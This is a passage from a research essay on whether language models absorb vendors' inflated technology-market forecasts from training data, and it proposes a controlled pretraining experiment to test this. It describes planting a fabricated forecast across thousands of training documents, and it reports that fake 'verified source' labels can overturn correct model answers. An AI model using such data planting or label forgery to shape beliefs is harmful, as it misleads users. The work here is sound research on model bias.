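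Finetuning reversed the extrapolation, and the forecasts went from slightly misleading to slightly useful for predicting which returns would be higher. But the finetuned model's average forecast was more than twice the actual return, while the original model's was right, so finetuning also appears to have introduced a new error. Removing one cause of optimism does not guarantee unbiased forecasts, so a developer would need to check the average forecast as well as the response to trends.

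*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* attributes the original bias to pretraining text such as financial journalism and analyst reports, perhaps reinforced by human feedback in post-training. This explanation is close to the inheritance claim, but the researchers did not trace the bias to any text. Removing the bias by finetuning doesn't show where it came from, because finetuning can remove a bias whatever its origin.

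No formula gives the best forecast for a technology market. A developer could instead train a model on what happened to past technologies, provided the examples included the ones that failed.

### Filtering out commercial pages

Removing commercial pages from the training data would remove a lot of true information, though it seems simpler than teaching a model to judge them. Vendors' pages are often the best source for what a product does, what it costs and when it will go on sale, and company announcements can reveal plans that no one outside the company knows. Leaders of AI companies have recently forecast AI progress better than most outsiders, so a filter that removed their statements would have made a model's forecasts of AI worse.

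Filtering out press releases would not reliably remove the forecasts, because blogs and comment sections that repeat them can remain. It would also leave the model fewer examples from which to learn to discount commercial forecasts, which it might need to do when a web search returns a new one.

A narrower filter could remove only the sentences that contain forecasts. Another option is to keep the forecasts and add corrections. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training on false claims with explicit negative labels and paired corrections. For a forecast, the correction would be the outcome, such as "the forecast was 50 billion devices, and the later count was 21.7 billion". Labels alone may not be enough, since Slocum and colleagues' warnings barely weakened belief in plausible false claims. An outcome might work better because it gives the model a figure to learn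 in place of the forecast, but it isn't available until the forecast's date has passed.

### A proposed experiment

Researchers could train matched models with and without commercial forecasts, and with and without source labels. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

An experimenter would use Common Crawl snapshots from before 2016, so that the text could not contain the outcomes of forecasts for 2018 to 2025. The experimenter would make four versions of the training data. Two would keep all commercial forecasts, and two would replace them, including copies in news and blogs, with other passages on the same subjects that contain numbers. In one version of each pair, the domain name would appear before every document until a final stage of training without domain names, as in MeCo. All four versions would keep sales figures and product information.

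Each version would need two models with different random starting points. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) uses a similar control. It compares a model trained on a false fact with one trained on the true fact, and trains a second model on the true fact to measure how much two such models disagree by chance. Gao, Wettig and colleagues put pretraining a 1.6-billion-parameter model at roughly 1,500 GPU hours, so eight such models would take about 12,000.

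The experimenter would then choose about 200 technology markets for which vendors had published forecasts by 2015, without checking how those forecasts turned out. Every model would estimate each market's size from a neutral prompt with no source label. The prompt would avoid phrases like "is expected to reach", which would encourage the models to give a vendor's figure.

The main measure would be how far the commercial forecasts pull a model's estimates. Let $K$ be the estimate from a model that kept the forecasts, $R_1$ and $R_2$ the estimates from the two matching models without them, and $V$ the typical commercial forecast. The experimenter would fit this line across the markets:

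$$\log\frac{K}{R_1} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{V}{R_2}.$$

A pull $\beta$ of 0 means the forecasts for particular markets had no effect, and 1 means the model adopted them completely. The constant $\alpha$ captures any general rise in estimates across all markets. If a model without the forecasts estimates 20 billion devices, the vendor forecast 50 billion, and the model with the forecasts estimates 30 billion, the pull for that market is log 1.5 / log 2.5, or about 0.44 (taking $\alpha$ as zero). Using the same model without the forecasts in both ratios would create a false pull, because an estimate that was low by chance would raise both. If each ratio used a different model trained without the forecasts, random variation would only make the pull look somewhat smaller.

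Three other measures would use the later outcomes or test how the models use the figures:

- **Directional bias:** the average logarithm of estimate divided by outcome. A model could absorb commercial forecasts and become more accurate if the vendors were right.
- **Overconfidence:** the share of outcomes inside the models' 90% ranges.
- **Use of the figure:** decisions that depend on a market's size without asking for it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* reports that a model can give a false answer to every direct question yet act on it in only a minority of decisions, and can also answer correctly but decide wrongly.

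The hypotheses predict different results for the models that kept the forecasts:

| Hypothesis | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Models inherit commercial forecasts, and labels don't help | Pull well above 0, and errors closer to the vendors' than in models without the forecasts | The same |
| Models inherit them, and labels teach a source discount | The same as above | Less pull from publishers with poor records than from those with good ones |
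| Labels only keep each source's claims apart | The same as above | Little pull from any publisher unless the prompt includes its address |
| The errors come from extrapolation or general enthusiasm | Pull near 0, and errors similar to those of models without the forecasts | The same |

Data from 200 markets would be enough to measure the pull to within about 0.12 either way if, on the logarithmic scale, the random variation in each estimate had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the gaps between vendors and models had one of 0.8. Both standard deviations are guesses, and the result would be less certain if the markets rise and fall together.

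A pull near zero might only mean that the models were too small to memorize the forecasts. To check this, the experimenter could plant a forecast for an invented product in several thousand training documents. If the models did not give that figure when asked, the experiment would be too insensitive to provide evidence against the inheritance claim. The experimenter could then give all the models the same post-training to see whether any effect remains once they are assistants.

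### Sources that change and labels that anyone can copy

A source's past record can be a poor guide to its next forecast. Ericsson forecast 50 billion devices by 2020, about 2.3 times the 21.7 billion that IoT Analytics counted at the end of that year. But by 2016 the company expected 28 billion by 2021. A model that divided the new forecast by 2.3 would have estimated about 12 billion, which is further from the 2020 count than the undiscounted forecast. Adding the year to each label would let a model learn that a source has changed, but it would leave fewer resolved forecasts under each label.

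Labels are also easy to imitate, and a fake label can still affect a model. In the MeCo experiments, an invented web address, factquizmaster.com, improved answers to general-knowledge questions. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that, in seven of eight models, endorsements attributed to a "verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model had gotten right.

Source labels are harder to fake in training data than in a prompt, because the crawler records each page's address and the page's author can't change that record. However, a vendor can buy an old domain with a good reputation or place its press release on a news site. For prompts, developers could reserve special tokens for source labels and prevent users and web pages from producing them. This would protect the labels from forgery but not guarantee that a source deserves its label.

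### Forecasts that never resolve and discounts that do not transfer

Most claims on the web never become usable training questions. Chandak and colleagues generated 744,963 questions from news articles and kept 7% of them. They also removed every question with a numeric answer, which would have excluded direct questions about market size. Yes-or-no questions about whether a market will pass some threshold avoid that problem, but existing training sets cover short periods: days to weeks in *Future-as-Label* and 7 to 90 days in the GPT-OSS study. A forecast for 2030 can't produce a reward until 2031, and even then firms may disagree about what to count.

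The outcomes of old forecasts are known, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may appear in pretraining data. Training on long-range forecasts therefore requires models whose pretraining data ends years ago, like those in the proposed experiment. Few small publishers would have enough resolved forecasts for a model to learn how much to discount each one's predictions.

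A single discount for all market-research press releases could be badly wrong for a particular technology. *AI 2027* forecast annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company, and the actual figure was about $65 billion. Multiplying that forecast by 0.4, a reasonable correction for connected devices, would have given $15 billion, which is too low by a factor of 4.3 instead of 1.7.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* describes a core limitation of giving each source a single rating, which is that a source's reliability depends on the claim. Separate discounts for each technology and time horizon would help, but they would need more resolved forecasts, which are scarcest for new technologies. When a publisher's record comes from a different technology, it may be safer for a model to widen its range than to move its central estimate.
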